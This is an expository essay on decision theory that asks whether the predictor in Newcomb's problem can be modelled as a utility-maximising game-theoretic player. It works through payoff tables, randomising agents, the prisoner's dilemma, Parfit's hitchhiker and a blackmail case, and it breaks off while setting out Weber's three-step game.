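# Can a predictor be modelled as a utility-maximising player?

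## Two ways to describe a predictor

In decision theory, the study of how someone ought to choose under uncertainty, a predictor is a person or mechanism that acts on a forecast of someone else's choice. The person making that choice is called the agent. Philosophers became interested in these cases because what the agent receives depends on a forecast of what she will do, even though she acts too late to change anything the predictor has done. Game theorists, who study choosers whose results depend on one another, often replace the forecasting mechanism with a second player, who has preferences and chooses whatever best satisfies them. This replacement is convenient but may not be harmless.

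### Newcomb's problem

The best-known predictor is the one in Newcomb's problem. William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist, devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick restated it in 1974 in Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column that Gardner turned over to him.

The agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this and has excellent reason to trust the predictor, but she does not know which forecast it made.

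| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking both boxes is that it brings $1,000 more in each column of the table. The million is already in the closed box or it is not. If it is, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. This is called the dominance argument, because game theorists say that one option dominates another when it does better whatever the other side has done.

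The expected-utility argument goes the other way. It weighs each result by how probable the result is, given the act. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is right, the same for both acts, and let utility be proportional to money. Then:

- one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × *p*
- two-boxing is worth 1,000 × *p* + 1,001,000 × (1 − *p*)

With a predictor that is right nine times in ten, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. They are equal at *p* = 0.5005, a cutoff that many of Gardner's readers worked out. The two arguments therefore conflict even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

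Of the first 148 readers who wrote in with a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both; most of the others thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent. Philosophers are not much closer to agreement. After fifty-seven years of debate, Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, tried to settle the question in favour of taking both boxes, at least for any predictor that anyone could build today.

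Nozick distrusted the expected-utility argument because of cases like this one. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because academics are more likely to have the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice is evidence about the gene but does not affect it. Causal decision theory generalises this point by counting only what an act brings about, and it recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory also counts what an act indicates, and it recommends taking only one.

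### A rule and a player

The usual statement of the problem contains very little about the predictor. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) puts the essential part in a single condition: the large sum is in its box if and only if the predictor has forecast that the agent will leave the small one. A fixed mapping of this kind, from what the predictor forecasts to what it does, is a response rule. Newcomb's has two lines:

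- forecast one-boxing: fill the closed box
- forecast two-boxing: leave it empty

Nozick added a third. If the predictor forecasts that the agent will let some random event decide, it leaves the box empty.

A predictor described only by a response rule has no motive. Neal sets out thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem, which he takes to be largely uncontroversial. They cover the order of events, the accuracy of the forecasts, the agent's freedom to reconsider, and her indifference to the predictor's wealth, but none of them gives the predictor a goal. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, likewise observe that predictors in the wider literature are generally not strategic and that their behaviour is fixed from the start. Wolpert and Benford's *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) calls such a participant a "Nature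 player", which has exactly one strategy available, so that its "choice" of that strategy is automatic.

The second description derives the predictor's behaviour from a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The simplest candidate is the accuracy payoff, which gives the predictor 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Filling the box counts as predicting one-boxing, and leaving it empty counts as predicting two-boxing. If a player with this payoff is sure that the agent will one-box, it fills the box, because doing so gets it 1 rather than 0. If it is sure that she will two-box, it leaves the box empty for the same reason. In both cases, the player does what the rule prescribes.

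But the rule fixes the predictor's response to a forecast as part of the problem, while the utility function fixes only the predictor's preferences. With the utility function, we therefore have to work out the response again whenever the predictor's beliefs or information change.

### Some terms from game theory

A best response is an action with the highest expected utility, given what the other player does or what one believes the other will do. If a predictor with the accuracy payoff assigns a 70% probability to one-boxing, filling the box has an expected utility of 0.7 and leaving it empty has an expected utility of 0.3, so filling it is the best response.

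A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, such as tossing a fair coin and taking one box on heads.

A policy is a plan that covers every situation the player might face. If both boxes were transparent, for example, "take one box if the million is there and both if it is missing" would be a policy for the agent, even though she will face only one of the two situations. Newcomb's response rule also has the form of a policy, but no player chose it.

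Two more terms describe the outcome of a whole game, and a small example from Kovařík and colleagues shows the difference between them. Row chooses up or down, Column chooses left or right, and each cell lists Row's utility first and Column's second.

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row: down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Here the equilibrium is down and left, where Row gets a utility of 2 and Column gets 1. Row would get 0 by switching to up, and Column would get 0 by switching to right.

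A commitment outcome, which economists call a Stackelberg equilibrium, arises when one player (the leader) fixes a strategy first and the other (the follower) sees it and best-responds. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the first game, but Column now moves first and Row sees the move. If Column fixes left, Row answers with down and Column gets 1. If Column fixes right, Row answers with up and Column gets 2. Column therefore fixes right, and the utilities are 1 for Row and 2 for Column. Once Row has gone up, Column would get 3 by switching to left, so the outcome holds only because Column's choice is already fixed.

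### Why the prediction is counterfactual

Suppose the agent takes one box and gets the million. Only the first line of the response rule has applied, but the second still holds. If she had been going to take both boxes, the predictor would have forecast that and left the closed box empty. The prediction is counterfactual in the sense that the problem specifies both what the predictor did and what it would have done if the agent had been going to choose otherwise. Someone who watched only this agent could not distinguish Newcomb's predictor from a philanthropist who fills the box for everybody, because the two differ only in how they would have treated an agent who was going to take both boxes.

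In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014) use this feature to explain why people disagree about the boxes. The contents of the closed box do not depend causally on the choice, which comes later, but they may depend on it counterfactually, meaning that if the choice had been different, the forecast would have been different too. On their account, one-boxers assume this counterfactual dependence, while two-boxers hold the forecast fixed. A two-boxer who finds only her $1,000 therefore believes that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have been wrong and she would have had nothing.

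That diagnosis seems right about where the disagreement lies, but two-boxers don't need to deny as much as it implies. A two-boxer can agree that if she had been going to one-box all along, the predictor would have noticed and filled the box. But she denies that this helps her now, when the box is already full or empty. The response rule and the predictor's accuracy together settle what the predictor would have done, but not whether that helps her now.

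### The claim and its first challenge

In a discussion of the post "Implementing Decision Theory" on the forum LessWrong, Nicolas Macé suggested that problems with one agent and a perfect predictor can be read as two-player sequential games. The agent acts first, as the leader, and the predictor follows with its best response after seeing her action.

This idea dates back to at least 1974, when Nozick quoted a reader, Robert Heppe, who held that Newcomb's situation "is isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". Nozick replied that anyone who matches a hard case with an easy one must also explain why the hard case is less clear, and that the explanation must not rely on a difference that would justify deciding the two cases differently.

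A more specific challenge to Macé's claim was whether the predictor must have a utility function and, if so, what it is. The inventor of a thought experiment can give the predictor any behaviour, such as filling the box only for people it expects to take both, or only for those it expects to toss a coin. Some of these rules might not be what any utility maximiser would follow. Macé conceded that the behaviour might not fit utility maximisation under any beliefs. His guess, a weaker claim than his original one, was that a broadly game-theoretic approach could still work where there are other reasons to treat the predictor as someone with purposes, for instance one who has overlooked a crucial hypothesis or who optimises only mildly.

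He answers three questions in passing in that sentence, and only one is about utility. Anyone who models a predictor as a player has to specify the predictor's utility, what information it has when it acts, and how the agent reasons, and answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The accuracy payoff gives the right response to a confident forecast in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor could be given other payoffs. According to *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, much of the literature treats the predictor as an antagonist, for example by making its utility the negative of the agent's. Such a predictor would never put a million dollars in anyone's box. Anyone rewriting the predictor's rule as utility maximisation therefore has to specify a utility function and check it against every line of the rule, including Nozick's line about agents who randomise.

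A utility function alone does not determine the predictor's action, so the model must also specify what the predictor knows. Macé's follower observes the agent's act, but Newcomb's predictor cannot, because the act has not happened yet. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in a shorter text under the same title, object on this ground to a two-stage game in which the agent moves and the predictor then responds, since it breaks the stipulation that the predictor goes first. Neal is equally strict about the order, and wants the boxes filled before the agent enters the room where she deliberates. Defenders of the follower model can answer that a perfect forecast carries the same information as observing the act. That may be so, but the answer depends heavily on the forecast being perfect, and it leaves open what is being forecast. A predictor might foresee how the agent's coin will land, or only that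 she is going to toss one.

Wolpert and Benford trace the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem to two different games. In the first, the probability of each forecast given each act is fixed, and the agent chooses only how likely she is to perform each act. One-boxing is then best if the predictor is accurate enough. In the second, the agent's choice and the forecast are statistically independent, and two-boxing is best whatever the forecast is. They prove that the two games cannot both apply, and conclude that Newcomb's question is ambiguous until someone specifies the game.

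Neal rejects the independent game because a forecast that is independent of the choice shows no skill, and the story requires a skilled predictor. In his view, a two-boxer does not need that game. She can accept that the forecast is statistically tied to her choice and still deny that this is a reason to take one box, because her choice does not cause the forecast. If he is right, two people can agree on the predictor's utility and information and still disagree about the boxes. They would have much less to disagree about in Macé's game, where the agent acts first and that act causes the predictor's response.

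## When a response rule maximises some utility

The simplest kind of predictor is always sure which act the agent will perform, and its rule assigns one response to each act. The behaviour of such a predictor maximises some utility function, however odd the rule may be. When a reader challenged him, Macé conceded that a predictor's behaviour might not maximise any utility function, but he did not need to concede this for the simplest kind.

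### A utility function for any rule

Write *f* for the response rule, so that *f*(*a*) is what the predictor does when it forecasts act *a*. Then let the predictor's utility be

*u*(*a*, *r*) = 1 if *r* = *f*(*a*), and 0 otherwise,

where *a* is the agent's act and *r* is the predictor's response. If the predictor is sure of *a*, the response *f*(*a*) gets it 1 and every other response gets it 0. So *f*(*a*) is its best response, and nothing ties with it. The same holds for every act, so a player with this utility follows the whole rule.

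The proof works for any rule. For example, a predictor could reverse Newcomb's rule and fill the closed box only for people it expects to take both boxes. Its utility is 1 when it fills a two-boxer's box or leaves a one-boxer's box empty, and 0 otherwise. The agent does best by taking both boxes, which gets her $1,001,000, and she reaches that answer whether she models the predictor as a rule or as a player. For Newcomb's own rule, the same construction gives the accuracy payoff.

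The proof is easy because the utility function merely restates the rule. The predictor's only aim is to do what the rule prescribes, so the function cannot explain why the predictor acts as it does. If we allow ties, the function need not even identify the rule. A constant utility, say 0 for every combination of act and response, makes every response a best response and so fits every rule.

Economists who study revealed preference face the same difficulty when they ask whether someone's observed choices could have come from maximising a utility function. They usually deal with it by assuming that the chooser wants more of some good. Freer and Martinelli, in *A Utility Representation Theorem for General Revealed Preference*, do this for players in games. They take each player's money payoffs as known and assume that she prefers more money to less. Given the other players' strategies, each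 of her own strategies gives her a lottery over money, so she chooses a lottery by choosing a strategy.

Her choices fit some utility function of this kind if and only if they never form a certain sort of cycle. For example, if she picks lottery *x* when she could have had *y*, and on another occasion picks *y* when she could have had something strictly better than *x*, no utility function that increases with money fits both choices. (Roughly, one lottery is strictly better than another if it offers a higher chance of getting more than any given sum.) The shortest such cycle is a single choice of one lottery when a strictly better one was available.

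Now suppose that the perverse predictor earns $10 for a correct prediction and nothing for a wrong one. When it is sure that the agent will one-box, it leaves the box empty and gets nothing, although it could have had $10. Its rule is the same as before, but it now fails the test because we can no longer invent the payoffs. The predictor's attitude to risk can't explain the failure, since Freer and Martinelli do not assume that players maximise expected utility.

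What it means to claim that a predictor maximises utility therefore depends on how we restrict the utility function. Requiring unique best responses rules out the constant function but not the one in the proof. We can also require that one function cover agents who randomise, or that the predictor's interests come from the story instead of being made up. Either of these further requirements rules out some well-known predictors.

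### An agent who randomises

Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty if it predicts that the agent will let a random event decide. Suppose she takes both boxes with probability *q*, and the predictor foresees *q* but not the outcome of the random event. Suppose also that the predictor's utility depends only on which boxes she takes and whether the box is full.

Let *g* be what the predictor gains by filling the box, compared with leaving it empty, if she takes one box. Let *l* be what it loses by filling the box if she takes both. The expected advantage of filling is then

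(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *l*.

This expression is linear in *q* and equals *g* when *q* is 0. Nozick's rule prescribes a full box at that point, so *g* cannot be negative. The rule prescribes an empty box at every *q* above 0, so the expression cannot be positive there. But if *g* were positive, the expression would also be positive for small enough values of *q* above 0. Hence *g* must be 0, and the predictor must be indifferent between a full and an empty box when the agent is certain to take only one, which is the only case in which the rule prescribes the million.

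A utility function with *g* = 0 and *l* = 1 fits the rule, but only because the rule ties for the highest utility. A predictor with this utility cares only about not giving the million to people who take both boxes. It would do just as well by never giving anyone the million, so an agent who knew only its utility would have no reason to expect the million.

With the accuracy payoff, *g* and *l* are both 1, and the predictor fills the box whenever *q* is below 1/2. The agent's expected payoffs against this player and against Nozick's rule are as follows.

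| Probability of taking both | Against the accuracy payoff | Against Nozick's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | $1,000,010 | $10 |
| 0.25 | $1,000,250 | $250 |
| 0.49 | $1,000,490 | $490 |
| 0.75 | $750 | $750 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under Nozick's rule, an agent who can choose *q*, her probability of two-boxing, should take one box for certain. Against a utility-maximising predictor, she gains $10 for every percentage point she adds to *q*, as long as *q* stays below 1/2, so she can get as close as she likes to $1,000,500. At exactly 1/2 the predictor is indifferent. If it then leaves the box empty, she has no best choice, because for every *q* below 1/2 there is a higher one, also below 1/2, that earns her more. When *q* is 0.49, the predictor is right only 51% of the time, so it is far less reliable than the predictor in the story.

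Other payoffs bring the player closer to the rule. If *g* is 1 and *l* is 999, the predictor fills the box only when *q* is below 0.001, and the agent can gain at most a dollar by randomising. A larger *l* reduces her gain further, but never to zero. If only dollar amounts matter, this player is a good enough stand-in for Nozick's predictor.

Some other rules have no such approximation. Suppose the predictor fills the box only for people it expects to toss a nearly fair coin, with *q* between 0.4 and 0.6. The advantage of filling must then be zero or less at both *q* = 0 and *q* = 1. Because the advantage is a straight line in *q*, it must also be zero or less everywhere in between. Filling the box for a coin-tosser can therefore be a best response only if the predictor is indifferent at every *q*, which is the uninformative utility that fits every rule.

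Statisticians know the general form of this result from work on scoring rules, which are payments designed so that a forecaster does best by reporting honestly. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) credits a necessary condition to Osband (1985). If two probability distributions require the same report, every mixture of them must require it too. The rule for coin-tossers violates this condition because it prescribes an empty box for both kinds of people who are certain what they will do, but a full box for a mixture of the two.

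When there are only finitely many possible reports, *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) shows that a suitable payment exists if and only if the regions of belief that call for the different reports form a power diagram. To draw one, we give each report a point and a weight, then assign each belief to the report for which the squared distance from the belief to the point, minus the weight, is smallest. The borders between regions are always straight.

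A predictor that can either fill a box or leave it empty is like a forecaster with two possible reports. Since the agent has only two acts, the predictor's beliefs lie on a line from *q* = 0 to *q* = 1. The condition then reduces to requiring that each response be best on one unbroken stretch of the line and that the two responses tie where the stretches meet.

This restriction depends on the predictor's payoff being tied to a single act. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) shows that payments based on several observations allow far more flexible regions, such as those for reporting whether a variance is high, medium or low. The rule for coin-tossers also depends on whether the agent's choice is highly variable. Suppose she chooses twice, with a fresh toss each time. The predictor gets 1 for filling the box if her two choices differ and 0 if they match, and it gets 0.48 for leaving the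 box empty. Her choices differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is above 0.48 exactly when *q* is between 0.4 and 0.6. This predictor therefore has a motive to favour coin-tossers.

No number of extra observations makes Nozick's rule utility-maximising. The predictor's expected payoffs still change gradually with *q*, but the rule requires the predictor to clearly prefer filling the box at *q* = 0 and to lose that preference at the slightest chance of two-boxing.

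A predictor with two aims in strict order could have such a preference. Its first aim is never to give the million to someone who takes both boxes. It considers its second aim, to give the million to someone who takes one box, only when its options are equally good for the first. If there is any chance that the agent will take both, the predictor leaves the box empty. If she is certain to take one, both options satisfy the first aim, so the predictor fills the box to satisfy the second. This is exactly Nozick's rule, without ties. But no ordinary utility function can represent these preferences, because even a one-in-a-billion risk to the first aim would outweigh almost certain success in the second.

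Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, keeps a numerical payoff but lets it depend on the mixed strategy itself. In his game, the predictor announces that the closed box will hold the reward if and only if the agent takes that box alone with probability 1. The predictor's payoff is −1 if the contents conflict with this announcement and 0 otherwise. Against an agent with *q* = 0.01, the predictor therefore gets 0 for leaving the box empty and −1 for filling it, whatever she takes. Nozick's rule is now the unique best response.

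But this solution has drawbacks. The predictor can now value two outcomes differently even when the act, the contents and the money are the same, because the agents used differently weighted coins. The predictor also has to know *q*, which it can't learn from a single act. Once a payoff can depend directly on *q*, the easy proof applies again, because for any rule from mixed strategies to responses, we can give the predictor 1 for complying and 0 for not complying.

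Weber describes his assumptions as minimal. He writes that his conclusions require only that the predictor's payoff be negative whenever its prediction has some chance of being incorrect. If "incorrect" means that the box does not match the act, this is not enough to produce Nozick's rule. When *q* is 0.01, a full box and an empty box each have some chance of not matching the act, so the payoff is negative either way. The announcement decides the case because, under it, anyone who randomises counts as someone who does not take one box.

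Weber also considers replacing the predictor with a device that carries out the rule mechanically. The agent would behave in the same way, but he objects that modelling the predictor as a device cannot explain why the outcome suits the predictor's objectives. His own payoff function explains little more, because it gives the predictor a desire to keep its word without explaining why it gave its word.

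### Rules about how the agent reasons

Some rules are hard to model as maximising a utility even if nobody randomises. Suppose two people are both certain to take one box, one because they compared expected utilities and the other because they always take the option that comes first in the alphabet. The predictor fills the box for the first person and leaves it empty for the second. Their acts are the same, so a utility function defined on acts and responses ranks a full box against an empty one in the same way for both. The rule can maximise such a function only if a full box and an empty one have equal utility when a person takes one box.

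We can repair this by letting the utility depend on how the agent reasons as well as on what she does. The easy proof then works as before, with "performs act *a* after reasoning in manner *m*" in place of "performs act *a*". Such a utility need not be artificial. An examiner who gives marks for the method as well as the answer has preferences of this kind.

However, the repair changes the agent's side of the game. Her strategies must now include ways of reasoning, which she may not be able to choose. Some decision theorists call such problems unfair because they reward or punish the procedure behind a decision as well as the decision itself. An agent who happened to use the wrong procedure could not make up for it by choosing a different box.

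### A predictor that mirrors cooperation

So far we could choose any utility function that suited the rule. In many stories, though, the predictor already has interests, and we have to ask whether its rule serves them. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two accomplices who must separately decide whether to confess. Each is better off confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both remain silent. Game theorists call silence cooperation and confession defection. The game might look like this, with the agent's payoff first and the predictor's second.

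| | Predictor cooperates | Predictor defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A mirroring predictor cooperates if it forecasts cooperation and defects if it forecasts defection. If its forecasts are always right, an agent who cooperates gets 2 and an agent who defects gets 1. But mirroring is not a best response, because when the predictor forecasts cooperation, it gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. A player with the payoffs in the table would therefore defect whatever it forecast. An agent who knew this would defect as well, and both would get 1 instead of the 2 they could get under mirroring.

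The rule would maximise the predictor's utility if we gave the predictor a bonus for matching the agent's act. With a bonus of 1.5, the predictor gets 3.5 from mutual cooperation, which is more than the 3 it gets from exploiting a cooperator. But the predictor would then prefer to cooperate with a cooperator, so the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

Brams and Kilgour (2017) leave the prisoner's dilemma out of *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* for this reason. They look only at games in which the predictor has no dominant strategy, since otherwise it would have no use for a forecast. Here is one of those games, with each player's outcomes ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

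| | Predictor: left | Predictor: right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: up | 3, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Agent: down | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |

The predictor's best response to up is left, and its best response to down is right. An agent who expects an accurate forecast is therefore choosing between 3 and 1, and she chooses up. Without prediction, this outcome would be unstable, because she would rather go down if the predictor goes left. No other cell is stable either, so the game has no equilibrium unless the players randomise. The predictor's rule in this game follows from its payoffs, so we do not have to invent a motive for it.

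Brams and Kilgour find eight such games in which good predictions lead to an outcome both players prefer to the equilibrium. In three of the eight, swapping the players' roles would give the new predictor a dominant strategy, so its forecast would no longer affect its choice.

### Is the other prisoner a predictor?

Several philosophers have nevertheless treated the prisoner's dilemma as a problem about prediction. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that it is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000 and receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner does not take the $1,000.

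Lewis gets from Newcomb's problem to the Prisoner's Dilemma by removing whatever he considers inessential to Newcomb's. The prediction need not come before the choice, provided that the choice cannot affect it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome could support one, such as a computer that sends a pulse of current to a machine that puts money in the box. Another such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same predicament and see what it does. The replica need not be a good one, so the other prisoner, who is in the same predicament, counts as one.

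Lewis also gives a general formula for how reliable the replica must be for the arguments to conflict. Let *r* be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The average reliability must be above (1 + *r*)/2, which is 0.5005 for the usual amounts. In the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent gains 1 by defecting and gains 2 if the other player cooperates, so *r* is 1/2 and the cutoff is 0.75. Most pairs of strangers would probably not reach that cutoff.

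In Lewis's argument, if the prisoners' choices match, it is because they think alike, not because one foresees the other's choice and decides to match it. The argument therefore supplies no motive for mirroring. Two prisoners who both reason causally will both defect and get 1 each, even though each is an accurate replica of the other. Lewis thought that they should defect, just as he thought that one should take both boxes. Likeness produces cooperation only if the prisoners share a way of reasoning that favours it, such as evidential reasoning.

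Not everyone accepts the identification of the Prisoners' Dilemma with Newcomb's problem. Woodward, in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects even the claim that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. Weber thinks it is hard to justify treating the predictor as a replica of the agent in any concrete case, and notes that Nozick's original problem is not symmetric. The difference that matters here is that a prisoner gives something up by cooperating, whereas Newcomb's predictor is not usually described as losing anything by filling the box.

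In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, Brams (1975) had already described the dilemma as a Newcomb problem with symmetric payoffs. He extended the assumption of predictability to both prisoners and treated one as a leader and the other as a follower. With the payoffs above, the leader should cooperate, by the expected-utility argument, if the follower's choice matches hers more than three times in four.

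Weber objects that Brams takes the probability of a correct prediction as given, and that this assumption generally conflicts with the game's equilibrium. For example, a follower who expects the leader to cooperate gets 3 by defecting and 2 by matching her. If he maximises his own payoff, he will not match her, and the assumed probability will be wrong.

Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, tries to supply the missing motive through repetition. He models Newcomb's problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which one-boxing counts as cooperation, and argues that players should defect (two-box) if they meet only once but cooperate if they meet an indefinite number of times. He thinks both answers seem plausible because Nozick does not make clear which case he is describing. The symmetry of the game also implies that payoff-maximising players will behave alike,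 which explains why the predictions come true without a supernatural predictor.

Repetition can make it worthwhile to mirror cooperation. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *d* of another, and that both players cooperate until one of them defects, after which both defect for good. A player who always cooperates expects a total of 2/(1 − *d*). A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good if *d* is 1/2 or more. If *d* is 0.8, for example, the totals are 10 and 7. A predictor with the ordinary payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma then has good reason to cooperate with someone it expects to cooperate.

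This is weaker than Schmidt-Petri's conclusion, because repetition makes cooperation possible without making it the only reasonable choice. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, defecting remains a best response for both, however long the series is. Cooperation also depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they knew, they would defect in that round, which would leave them no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

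The larger problem is that the model may not fit Newcomb's story well. The agent meets the predictor only once, and the predictor's earlier successes with other people are not earlier rounds of her game. The model also requires the predictor to have unusual preferences. It must prefer to leave the box empty whatever the agent chooses, yet it must also prefer putting $1,000,000 in the box for a one-boxer to leaving it empty for a two-boxer. A predictor that paid with its own money and cared only about money would have the first preference but not the second, since it would lose $1,000,000 to the one-boxer and at most $1,000 to the two-boxer.

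### The driver and the blackmailer

Another well-known predictor has an ordinary motive, which is to get paid. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller will die in the desert unless a passing driver takes her to town. She has no money on her but could pay him once they arrive. The driver is an excellent judge of character and takes her only if he predicts that she will pay.

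Suppose the payment is $100 and the trip costs the driver $20. If she is going to pay, he makes $80 by taking her and nothing by leaving her. If she isn't, he loses $20 by taking her. His rule is therefore the unique best response in both cases, given interests that any driver might have.

The rule and the player can still differ if the traveller randomises. If she pays with probability *s*, the driver's expected gain from the trip is 100*s* − 20 dollars, so he takes her whenever *s* is above 0.2. He would take a traveller who pays with probability 0.21, for an expected $21, but a driver who took only people certain to pay would leave her behind.

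In this story, the traveller has the credibility problem, because she would not want to keep her promise once she was in town. Paying would then bring her nothing, so if she considers only the effects of her choice at that point, she will keep her $100. A driver who foresees this will leave her in the desert.

In cases of blackmail, it is the predictor whose word is in doubt. Suppose that a blackmailer knows a secret whose exposure would cost the agent $10,000, and that he can demand $1,000 for his silence. Making the demand costs him $10 in effort, and exposing her would cost him $100 in legal risk. His response rule has two parts:

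- demand money from people he predicts will pay, and leave everyone else alone
- expose anyone who refuses

The first part serves his interests, because he makes $990 by threatening someone who pays and loses at least $10 by threatening someone who refuses. The second part goes against his interests, because once the agent has refused, exposing her costs him another $100 and gains him nothing. If he decides again at that point, he will not expose her.

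What the agent should do depends on how we describe him and on when she makes up her mind.

| | The blackmailer follows his rule | The blackmailer maximises his payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She decides after the demand | Pay, and lose $1,000 instead of $10,000 | Refuse, and lose nothing |
| She settles her policy before the prediction | Refuse, and receive no demand | Refuse, and receive no demand |

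The two descriptions differ only in the top row. There, a blackmailer who follows the rule would carry out his threat, whereas one who maximises his payoff is bluffing, and an agent who knows the blackmailer's payoffs can tell.

An accurate blackmailer never has to decide whether to carry out his threat, because he makes no demand of people who would refuse. Nash equilibrium therefore does not exclude such threats. If his target would pay on demand and he would expose her for refusing, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists often exclude pairs of strategies like this one by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player best-responds from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

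Weber imposes the same requirement on Newcomb's predictor. Without it, he notes, the predictor could leave the box empty for everyone. An agent who expected this would take both boxes, so the predictor would always be right. But suppose someone took only the closed box while the predictor could still change its contents. A predictor that cared about accuracy would then put the money in, so its threat to leave the box empty regardless is not credible.

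We can make the blackmailer's threat credible by changing his payoffs. If he values revenge at more than $100, exposing someone who refuses becomes his best response. The threat could also be credible if he would lose more than $100 in later business once word got out that he had backed down. For some predictors, we don't even have a motive to start from. The counterfactual mugger, for instance, rewards people for what they would have paid him had a coin landed the other way, and the usual story doesn't specify what he gains by doing so.

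## What the predictor knows when it acts

With the accuracy payoff, the solution to Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor can see the agent's choice. Each cell in the table below lists the agent's dollar payoff first and the predictor's accuracy payoff second.

| | Predictor fills the box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box | $1,000,000; 1 | $0; 0 |
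| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000; 0 | $1,000; 1 |

### One table, two solutions

Assume first that neither side can see what the other does. Taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more in each column, so it is her best response to anything the predictor might do, including tossing a coin. The predictor knows the payoffs and can work out that she will take both. It then gets 1 by leaving the box empty and 0 by filling it, so it leaves it empty. Two-boxing with an empty box is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and the agent gets $1,000.

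If the predictor sees the choice before it acts, it fills the closed box for an agent who takes only that box and leaves it empty for one who takes both. An agent who foresees this is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, so she takes only the closed box. This is Macé's game, with the agent as leader and the predictor as follower, and its commitment outcome is one-boxing with a full box.

The payoffs are the same in both games, and only the predictor's information differs. That difference is worth $999,000 to the agent but nothing to the predictor, whose forecast is correct either way. If the predictor is sure that the agent will take both boxes when it can't see her choice, it has no reason to pay to see it.

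Timing matters only because it affects what each side can know. A predictor that acted an hour after the agent, without learning what she took, would be in the first game. If the predictor acted first and the agent could look into the box before choosing, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and a predictor that foresaw this would again leave the box empty. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* makes the related claim that the paradox is unchanged if the algorithm makes its "prediction" after the choice. That is plausible as long as the algorithm has the same evidence as before. If it could check which boxes the agent had taken, hardly anyone would argue for taking both.

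### What a perfect record can show

Since the forecast is correct in both solutions, a perfect record of accuracy does not show which game the agent is playing. If a hundred people took both boxes and found the closed box empty, the predictor may have watched each of them choose, or it may have worked out once that they would all take both boxes, without watching anyone.

A proof by Wolpert and Benford helps to explain why. Suppose the forecast is right with the same probability, above 1/2, whichever act the agent performs. If she might perform either act, her act and the forecast must be correlated. For instance, if the forecast is right 90% of the time and she is equally likely to take one box or both, she takes both boxes in 90% of the cases where the predictor forecast two-boxing, but in only 10% of the cases where it forecast one-boxing. Her act can be independent of the forecast only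 if she is certain to perform it, as she is in both solutions above. The forecast can then be perfectly accurate and still independent of her act.

A record that includes both kinds of people is more informative. If fifty people took one box and found it full, and fifty took both and found the closed box empty, the predictor must have known something about them as individuals or been extremely lucky. It need not have seen their choices, because it might have known something else about them that let it work out what they would choose.

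The earlier, 2009 version of *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* also claims that the utility functions of both sides are irrelevant. This is true of the paper's main result, which is that two sets of probabilities cannot both be free to vary and doesn't involve payoffs. But we need the payoffs to solve either game. For example, a predictor that preferred to be wrong, and could see the agent's choice, would fill the box only if the agent took both.

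### A predictor that may get a second move

Weber combines the two games into one. He calls the predictor a superior being, and his game has three steps:

1. The being puts either a reward *R* or nothing in the closed box. It announces that the box will hold *R* if and only if the agent is certain to take that box alone.
2. The agent, who has not seen what the being did, chooses one box, both boxes, or a probability of taking both. The open box holds a smaller reward *r*.
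3. With probability *p*, the being sees her strategy and may change the contents of the closed box. Otherwise the contents stay as they were.

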